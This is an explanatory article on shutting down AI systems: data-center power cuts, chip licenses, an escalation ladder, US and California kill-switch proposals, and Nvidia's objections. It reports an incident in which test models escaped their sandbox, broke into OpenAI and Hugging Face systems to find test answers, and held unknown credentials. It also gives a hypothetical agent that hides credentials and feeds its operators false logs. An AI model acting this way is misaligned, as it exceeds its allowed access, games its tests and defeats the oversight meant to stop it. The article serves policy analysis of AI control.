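# Physical Shutdown of AI Systems and Robot Fleets

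## Where AI runs and what could be switched off

Physical shutdown of AI means stopping an AI system by acting on the machines that run it. People could cut the electricity to a data center, damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, disable chips remotely, or halt a robot through its controls. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, but most of the equivalents for AI are still proposals.

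An *off-switch* is any mechanism that lets people halt an AI system or a machine regardless of what the system does. The press and lawmakers usually call it a "kill switch". It would be needed in a *loss of control*, when human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system. Whether an off-switch could work depends a good deal on where the AI is running, which may be far from where a company made it.

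### Training and serving

To train a model, a company feeds enormous amounts of data through specialized chips and gradually adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. The finished numbers, saved as a file, are the model's *weights*. *Serving* the model, also called *inference*, means loading that file onto chips and running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can serve the model.

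Training takes far more hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compares the energy used to train the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, to a year's power for a town of 4,000 Americans. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments and abandoned models. The trend in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* suggested that the largest training run two years later would use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

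Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers). Its weights, which anyone can download, take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. In July 2026 the chipmaker AMD (2026) published a working setup that runs a complete copy on eight of its processors. NVIDIA's instructions for the same model specify 16 of its newer chips or 32 older ones. Even 32 chips is tens of thousands of times fewer than 2.5 million. The comparison is loose because a company with millions of customers runs many copies at once, but a system trying to avoid shutdown would need only one.

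Smaller models need even less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the real lag was probably somewhat longer. By Epoch AI's measure, the best downloadable models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. The weights of models not far behind the frontier are therefore already stored on computers that no developer controls.

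Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that a dangerous system could be running in many more places than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder to spot. Outsiders have no complete map of even the large sites. The tracker described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, across 86 sites. It concentrates on facilities planned for roughly 100 megawatts or more, and a single server draws a tiny fraction of that. In *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, Sattler (2026) reports "a critical lack of data" on the number, size and location of US data centers, and notes that some owners conceal planned sites for security or competitive reasons. Sattler, who models electricity demand, wants the data for planning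 power plants, but it would also be useful to anyone who had to disconnect a particular building quickly.

Regulation has mostly focused on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes existing rules on AI computing as "a governance of training", because the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and similar regimes count the computation used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same bias in proposals for controls on chips, and warns that the line between training and running models may blur. Models now get better results by computing for longer when they answer, sometimes using about as much computation as a small training run. This makes shutdown somewhat easier, because a system that is dangerous only when it can compute heavily needs more hardware, which is easier to find.

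### Three kinds of hardware

The largest AI data centers are industrial sites that can use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates the data center figures from satellite images, permits and similar sources, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

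Such a site needs power, normally from the grid or from power plants at the data center, with backup power as well. It needs cooling, which together with other overheads adds roughly 20% to 40% to electricity use at peak and can limit how much computing the site runs. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to end up with electrical equipment for about 1,500 megawatts of computing but permanent cooling for about 1,390, so it would need mobile coolers to fill the gap. The site also needs a network connection, without which nobody can use the model and the model can do little to the outside world. Today it mostly doesn't need anyone's permission. A cloud customer needs an account and a password, but the chips will work for whoever supplies the electricity.

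An *edge device* is a computer outside a data center that can run AI locally, such as a phone, a home computer, a camera or the computer in a car. It runs on a battery or a wall socket, and a fan or its casing cools it. Once the model's weights are on its disk, it can run the model without a network. There is no operator to contact and no central list of where the devices are.

Robots are edge devices with motors. A *robot fleet* is a group of robots, vehicles or drones managed through a shared system, which may send them tasks, maps and software updates over a radio link. Fleets vary widely in how much they rely on that link. A machine with all the AI it needs on board may keep working without contact, while another stops as soon as it loses the signal. Stopping a robot can also hurt someone, which is a difficulty that servers don't have. A warehouse cart stands still when it loses power,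 but a drone falls. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped machine endangers no one its *safe state*, and cutting the power does not always put the machine in that state.

### What each option takes away

The physical options differ most basically in what they remove from the machine.

Some remove power. An operator can open a breaker inside the building, or a utility can disconnect the building from outside.

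Other shutdown methods disable electronics. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, could in principle damage equipment across a very wide area. A high-power microwave weapon is non-nuclear and uses a beam of radio energy to disrupt or damage electronics at short range.

A gentler idea is to withdraw a chip's permission to compute. The chip stays intact and powered, but its maker has designed it to stop or slow down without a signed, expiring *operating license*. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such chips in 2024. To issue licenses sensibly, the issuer would have to identify the chip requesting one. *Remote attestation* is meant to make this possible through a cryptographic report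 that proves to a distant party the chip's identity and the software it started with.

A robot's motion can also be switched off. An emergency stop can halt its motors while its computer keeps running.

Cutting the network does not fit this scheme, because a model without a connection is isolated but still running. But it remains a serious option. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, considered three ways to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: HEMP (the only one of the three that attacks the hardware), a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue one.

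### Five measures for comparing them

*Reach* is the share of the relevant machines that a measure can stop. The more reach a shutdown needs, the harder it is. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Vermeer as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing it globally is "an almost impossible thing to do".

*Speed* is the time until the machines stop. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so almost all of the delay comes from noticing that something is wrong, agreeing on it and reaching the person with the switch. Software that can copy itself could do so at any point before the machines stop.

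*Selectivity* is how far a measure spares everything except its target. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that the same kind of intervention can be narrow or broad. Disconnecting hardware, for example, could affect one chip or a whole data center full of other people's work. They recommend that officials look for the least disruptive step that halts the incident. To do that, officials need to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch, and how to check afterwards that it worked.

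*Reversibility* is whether people can undo the shutdown. They can restore power or renew a license, but burning out electronics does permanent damage. Officials will presumably act on weaker evidence if they can reverse a mistake within the hour than if they cannot reverse it at all.

An off-switch can fail in two ways. It may not stop the system, or it may operate when it should not because of error, attack or abuse (*false activation*). Designers can usually reduce one risk only by increasing the other. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-center chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop if it does not come. An attacker could not keep such a chip running by blocking the message, but blocking it could shut down every chip that depends on it, as could a network outage.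 If chips instead ran until they received a stop message, an attack or outage that blocked messages would not shut them down, but it could prevent the authorities from stopping them.

### The escalation ladder

Physical measures come late in any sensible response. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options for a US data center as a six-step ladder that ends with cutting grid power, the least precise and most expensive option. In the ladder, a deployer is a company that puts a model to use, often one it did not make, and a colocation operator rents out space in a shared data center.

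| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, canceling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
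| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms own the connections, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

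Colgan and colleagues rightly reject the view that the rungs are independent safeguards and therefore very unlikely to all fail together. A developer may be unwilling or unable to act, an intruder may have turned the monitoring against its owners, or people may not agree in time that control is lost. A capable AI system could bring about any of these by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people involved, which makes a joint failure "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

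The example given for the last rung is fairly modest. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates extra credentials for itself, so canceling the known ones is not enough. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer cannot control the modified agent or switch it off, but the hardware is in a colocation center, which has an address and an electricity supply.

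The ladder helps in about that range. Colgan and colleagues expect that governments might quickly override the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. They concede that a shutdown is unlikely to stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown, and they think some agents can already move rapidly to almost any device. The ladder also covers only facilities that serve frontier models in the United States, and it has no rung for phones, robots, or chips that stop on command.

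### The Hugging Face incident

Shutdown became a political issue in the summer of 2026, after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and no human had directed the break-in. They were trying to cheat by looking for the solutions to their test problems.

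Early reports were unclear about which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) first named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it corrected its description of the second model, saying it was an internal research prototype never intended for release. According to the August account, the prototype drove the main intrusion, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

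OpenAI took about ten days to connect the activity at Hugging Face to its own agents. A team inside OpenAI had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. The agents began using stolen access to Hugging Face around July 10. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company made the connection the next day and went public on July 21.

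The first two rungs of the ladder failed in this incident, and the third worked late. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents also held credentials that their operators did not know about. OpenAI could still stop the test runs, deactivate the prototype and encrypt it, because the model was running on its own infrastructure. But by July 19 the agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a shutdown order has to pass through computers of that kind.

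OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and changed its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI deliberately accepted some pauses over false alarms so that staff would act faster. Its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

*White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* reports that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on the disclosure. On July 23, two members of Congress announced an AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the break-in and blames GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The incident is the best argument for the bill, but it cannot have prompted it, because the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed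 anything (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

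## The view that an off-switch must be built before it is needed

Some people who worry about losing control of AI want companies and governments to start preparing a way to halt it now, before anyone urgently needs one. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down. In the announcement by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Steinhauser credits the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act with acting "before a crisis forces the question".

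The main argument is that people might have to stop a system within hours of discovering a problem, while some of the equipment that would help, particularly anything inside a chip, could take years to design and install. Advocates also doubt that anyone has a tested way to stop a system that resists. A government that waited for unmistakable danger might therefore be unable to act when it wanted to. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), likens a required kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison is somewhat generous because extinguishers, unlike AI kill switches, have a long record of working.

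Advocates disagree about what to build. Some want a law that requires AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models and lets the government order them to use it. Others want control over the hardware, through registered data centers, tracked chips and switches inside the chips, so that a halt does not depend on one company's software and goodwill.

The shutdown bill appeals to people who want very different futures for AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects developers who can stop their agents to release products sooner and win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill as a first step but says it doesn't address the risk of human extinction. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favored requiring a guaranteed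 shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but it doesn't show whether the requirement would work.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already taken AI models offline once, using a law meant for something else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

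Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of export law. The episode is a fair argument for a purpose-built power, because an order aimed at some users cut off all of them. But it also weakens the claim that officials would be helpless without a new law, since they found an existing power they could use and the company complied. This was an easy test, because Anthropic was serving the models from systems it controlled and the models were not resisting.

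The purpose-built power would come from H.R. 9917, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would cover a company if it offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and if the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

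A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Despite the "kill switch" in its title, the bill has no requirements for chips, power supplies or buildings, so a company could probably do all of this in software.

The revenue threshold also leaves out some plausible emergencies. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably earn far less than $500 million from its modified copy of a licensed model. The original developer might well be covered, but it cannot stop a copy it does not control. The Department of Homeland Security could change the definitions of covered companies and systems each year to include smaller firms, and it would have to consider how developers make their weights available. However, it could not give a developer control over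 a copy running elsewhere.

#### When the government could order a shutdown

The department could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would act through the director of its cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would check by audit or inspection.

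A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The drafters evidently wanted a shutdown to happen before any argument about it, which makes sense if speed matters and a mistaken order can be reversed.

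Breaking the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A company with $50 billion in revenue would take almost seven years to lose a year's revenue. The largest developers would have more to fear from a court order, which the Attorney General could seek separately, than from these penalties.

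Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Several other triggers require no harm. They include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that last definition could cover a coding agent that cheats on a task to make its work look finished. Officials would need a lot of judgment to decide which cases deserved an order.

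In another respect, the power is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the sponsors' draft, officials could use the emergency power only after an incident had occurred. A credible risk affects only the range of responses that officials must consider requiring companies to prepare. The broad triggers partly make up for this, because a system caught hiding from its monitors would qualify before it hurt anyone.

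#### The Hugging Face test

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming is deliberately probing a system for flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during such a test.

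The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because companies run these tests to provoke bad behavior and might run fewer if every success became a federal incident. A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's computers, since the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the whole run was a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would have excluded the prototype that drove the main intrusion, which was never meant for release. The department could change the definition of a covered system by rule, but the draft gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident. Congress should close this gap if it wants the law to cover the case that the bill's sponsors cite.

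The reporting deadline is also slow for an emergency law, because officials can't order a proportionate response to an incident they haven't heard about. A company would have 15 days to report after it became aware of an incident. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, so if the bill had applied, the company could have reported as late as August 4, two weeks after the public found out.

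At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which should help the bill if it has to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

### California's plan

California has taken up the same idea. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. It set up a group of experts to recommend changes to state law and explore how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down.

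*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. In it, Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field. He is more cautious about whether shutdown will work than the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

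California published its AI safety recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies should develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations also call for the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Newsweek describes the proposed shutdown power as a layered system of interventions with no single on-off switch.

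Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system, so the company would normally act first. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut a model down. The bill in the U.S. Congress would require a company to maintain that capability, but its draft provides for verification only after an emergency order. California's approach fits the argument for preparation better, because an untested switch may not work in an emergency.

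Even a successful demonstration on a cooperative model would show only that the company's staff know the procedure and that the controls are connected. The hardest case is a model with administrator access to the computers that carry the shutdown order, as OpenAI's agents had in July. A useful drill would have to include a simulated attack on the shutdown system to test whether the controls would still work against such a model.

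The California recommendations would also require much faster incident reporting than the federal bill. Companies would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents, down from 15 days under current state law, and 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

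The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill in Congress, would as introduced bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could leave California with a shutdown power but without the new reporting duties through which officials would learn when to use it. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since outlined a version that would preserve more protective state laws.

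### Whether companies' own controls are enough

A skeptic could reply that the leading companies are building off-switches anyway. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is much faster than the federal or California government could issue an order. If every large developer had a similar system, a law requiring the ability to stop output would add little to what they can already do.

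A law would still add something, because OpenAI chose to build its system and could choose to weaken it, perhaps when a competitor is ahead and false alarms are getting expensive. A law would also cover companies that had not recently suffered an embarrassing break-in. The 35 seconds are counted from the halt order. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly all the delay came before that point, so a faster switch alone would have saved very little time, and better monitoring would have saved far more.

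OpenAI's system is a good reason to drop the claim that nobody can halt a frontier model quickly. It does less to address the worry that a developer will not give the order to halt, or that an AI system will have taken over the computers that relay it. Because of these worries, some advocates focus on the hardware that runs the company's software.

### Control over the hardware

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has tried to work out what a worldwide halt would require. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, want governments to be able to act together to stop dangerous AI development and use, and to lift the restrictions once they know how to proceed safely. They consider computing hardware the best place to intervene, because authorities who know where the chips are can inspect them or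 shut them off.

They argue for starting early because keeping track of chips gets harder the longer governments wait, and because controlling a model's use may become impossible once its weights are public. They add that some of the technology does not exist yet, so it "must be developed before it is needed". Without serious effort now, they expect a halt to be difficult later "even if there is will to do so".

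Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that might contribute to a halt and grade how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technological hurdle stands in the way, "medium" that putting the measure into practice would take significant effort, and "low" that there is not even a working prototype or that important details are still undefined. They give 15 measures a high rating, 12 a medium one and 8 a low one. These are some of the ratings that matter most for an off-switch:

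| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centers periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at the data center | High |
| Concentrating AI computing in registered data centers | Medium |
| Locating chips through features built into them | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting computing through features built into chips | Low |
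| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |
| Making models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

The authors call the ratings preliminary, and the categories are broad. They list chip kill switches, for instance, as an example of control at the data center, which they rate high, but they give restrictions built into chips a low rating. A high rating means only that the technology is available. Governments could start inspecting data centers without new technology, but they would first have to agree on who inspects whom.

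Judging by the table, the argument from urgency seems to support different steps for tracking shipments and for building switches into chips. Governments could begin tracking shipments now, and waiting gains little while leaving more chips unaccounted for every month. For switches inside chips, urgency supports research and prototypes, but not yet an order to put a particular switch in every chip, because nobody knows which design would work.

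Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing will grow tenfold in two years. If that happened, chips installed during those two years would provide nine-tenths of the total at the end, so a switch built into all new chips could cover most AI computing fairly soon after factories adopted it. But two more years of delay would leave ten times as much computing without a switch. Older chips would also keep working, so switches in new chips would limit large training runs long before they could stop every copy of a model.

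Barnett and colleagues propose a simpler option if governments act early enough: a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only dozens of highly advanced factories make them, which are expensive, large and fragile. Rival countries could check that production had stopped without examining what anybody was computing. Existing chips would keep running, however, so a moratorium would slow the development of more powerful systems but would not switch off a system that already existed.

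The authors admit that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that waiting would make the intrusion worse. Controlling a few large sites before dangerous systems spread is less invasive than searching for copies afterwards, when governments might feel they had to monitor home computers. This argument is persuasive to anyone who already expects dangerous systems to arrive. Someone who thinks they may never arrive would be accepting a definite intrusion to prevent a harm that might never occur.

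#### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) turns many of the same ideas into a proposed "Compute Pause Button". Most of its authors are independent researchers, and one works with the campaign group PauseAI. The paper calls for stopping any training run that exceeds an agreed amount of computing, and for making such runs technically infeasible as well as illegal.

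The button stands for a set of controls that have to work together. Chips would have limits on how much they can compute or how many can be linked, and some would need an operating license. A global registry would track chips from factory to owner, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. Export controls and production quotas would give governments legal power over the supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these parts to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. For example, limits built into chips achieve little if people can easily buy unregistered ones, and a registry is not much use unless someone can act on its records.

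They compare enforcement to taxation. An employer withholds tax before paying a worker, and auditors look for evasion later. Similarly, a chip could refuse to start an unauthorized training run, and inspectors would look for runs that got through and seize illicit chips.

The button needs a threshold, and the paper mentions two figures common in regulatory proposals. One is a total of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for a training run. The other is a cluster of chips capable of 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the total in about 28 hours. Real clusters are less efficient and would take longer, but an international committee would still have little time to notice the run, meet and vote. The limit would have to operate automatically, or officials would need authority to act before the run began.

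Any fixed threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the threshold when a model matches earlier ones with fewer calculations. They concede that nobody has settled which tests the experts should use.

The paper's abstract says credible mechanisms already exist, but the paper acknowledges that some are not ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes. It also does not assume that the political will exists. Its urgency comes partly from a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is right, hardware that has yet to reach a working prototype is unlikely to be in enough chips in time, and controls that need no new chips become much more important.

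The pause button is also mainly a way to prevent dangerous systems from being trained. For a dangerous system that is already running, Barnett and colleagues list separate emergency measures. Authorities would trace the system to particular machines, perhaps through its internet addresses, and make it harder for the system to rent computers or open financial accounts. They think shutting down a system confined to data centers would be relatively straightforward technically, but they do not know whether a shutdown would be feasible if the system had spread widely to personal computers. As last resorts, they suggest research into partial grid shutdowns, electromagnetic pulse weapons and cyberweapons.

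## The view that built-in off-switches add more danger than they remove

Opponents of built-in off-switches think the switch is more likely to cause a disaster than a runaway AI system is. A mechanism that could stop such a system could also stop a hospital's computers. Because it would always be in the chip, someone could steal access to it, misuse it or trigger it by mistake even when no AI system had run away.

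The bluntest statement of this view is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025. It says the company's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run much of today's AI, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal security. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the piece, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). As that title suggests, Nvidia was also defending itself against an accusation that its chips had backdoors.

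### Nvidia, China and the H20

The accusation concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The company replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

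The regulator offered little public evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it relied on unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. Even if that were true, it would not show that Nvidia had put those technologies in a particular chip.

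But the regulator also pointed out, correctly, that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. Some people in Washington were trying to require remote controls while Nvidia was assuring customers that its chips had none. Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was preparing a bill to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that, in the same week as Nvidia's post, a senior US official said the government was discussing software or physical changes that would make chips easier to locate.

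The assurance did not satisfy Chinese authorities. By August 12, they had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Nvidia has since moved toward tracking its chips, but not toward building in off-switches. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software that data center owners could choose to install. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes a related feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes the company repeating that "there is no kill switch". Nvidia would not say then whether the software could prevent smuggling, but a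 year later its chief executive, Huang (2026), told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* on December 3 that the software, called Fleet Intelligence, helps "detect and prevent chip smuggling".

Supporters of mandatory location checks say the checks would not create the danger Nvidia warns about. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that a software update would be enough and would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That may be true of location checks, but they do not shut a chip down. The argument over stopping chips is likely to return soon, because Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

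### A single point of failure

Security engineers usually protect a system in layers, so that one mistake does not compromise the whole system. Nvidia argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, because whoever seizes it controls every chip that responds to it, and calls such a switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems, city traffic controls and self-driving cars, so an attack could harm many people who have no involvement with AI.

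That list, which also includes casino machines, is a little unfair to the proposals, since they mostly concern high-end chips. A law could exempt the scanners. But hospitals use data centers too, and attackers would still have good reason to steal a switch that reached only data centers.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia says the backdoor's existence alone undermined users' confidence. The comparison is a good warning about keeping powerful keys in one place, but it is less useful for judging what a thief would gain, since Clipper's keys would have opened private messages and an off-switch would only stop machines. Nvidia also says there is no such thing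 as a good "secret" backdoor. A switch required by a public law would not be secret, though someone could still steal its key.

One way to reduce this danger is to replace the stop command with operating licenses that must be renewed, as RAND and the Center for a New American Security have proposed. RAND's version would limit how many calculations a chip could perform per license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that a chip without a new license would drop to 1% of its normal performance. With no "off" message to forge, an intruder who wanted to stop the chips would have to block renewals until the licenses ran out, and in the meantime the owners could notice and repair the system.

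The same delay makes an expiring license a poor way to stop chips in an emergency. Suppose licenses last 30 days and chips renew them on dates spread evenly over the month. If the issuer stops renewing them today, the average chip will run for another 15 days, and some will run for nearly 30. By comparison, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in on its systems in less than a week. Much shorter licenses would stop the chips sooner but bring back the risk of a mass shutdown that comes with Nitzberg's minute-by-minute messages.

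### Buyers abroad

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, made an early version of the trust argument in 2024. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, he responded to the RAND and Center for a New American Security reports by asking American officials to imagine the positions reversed. The United States worries that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. Castro expects other countries to have the same worry about chips that Washington could shut down, and thinks "even close U.S. allies" would find them hard to accept.

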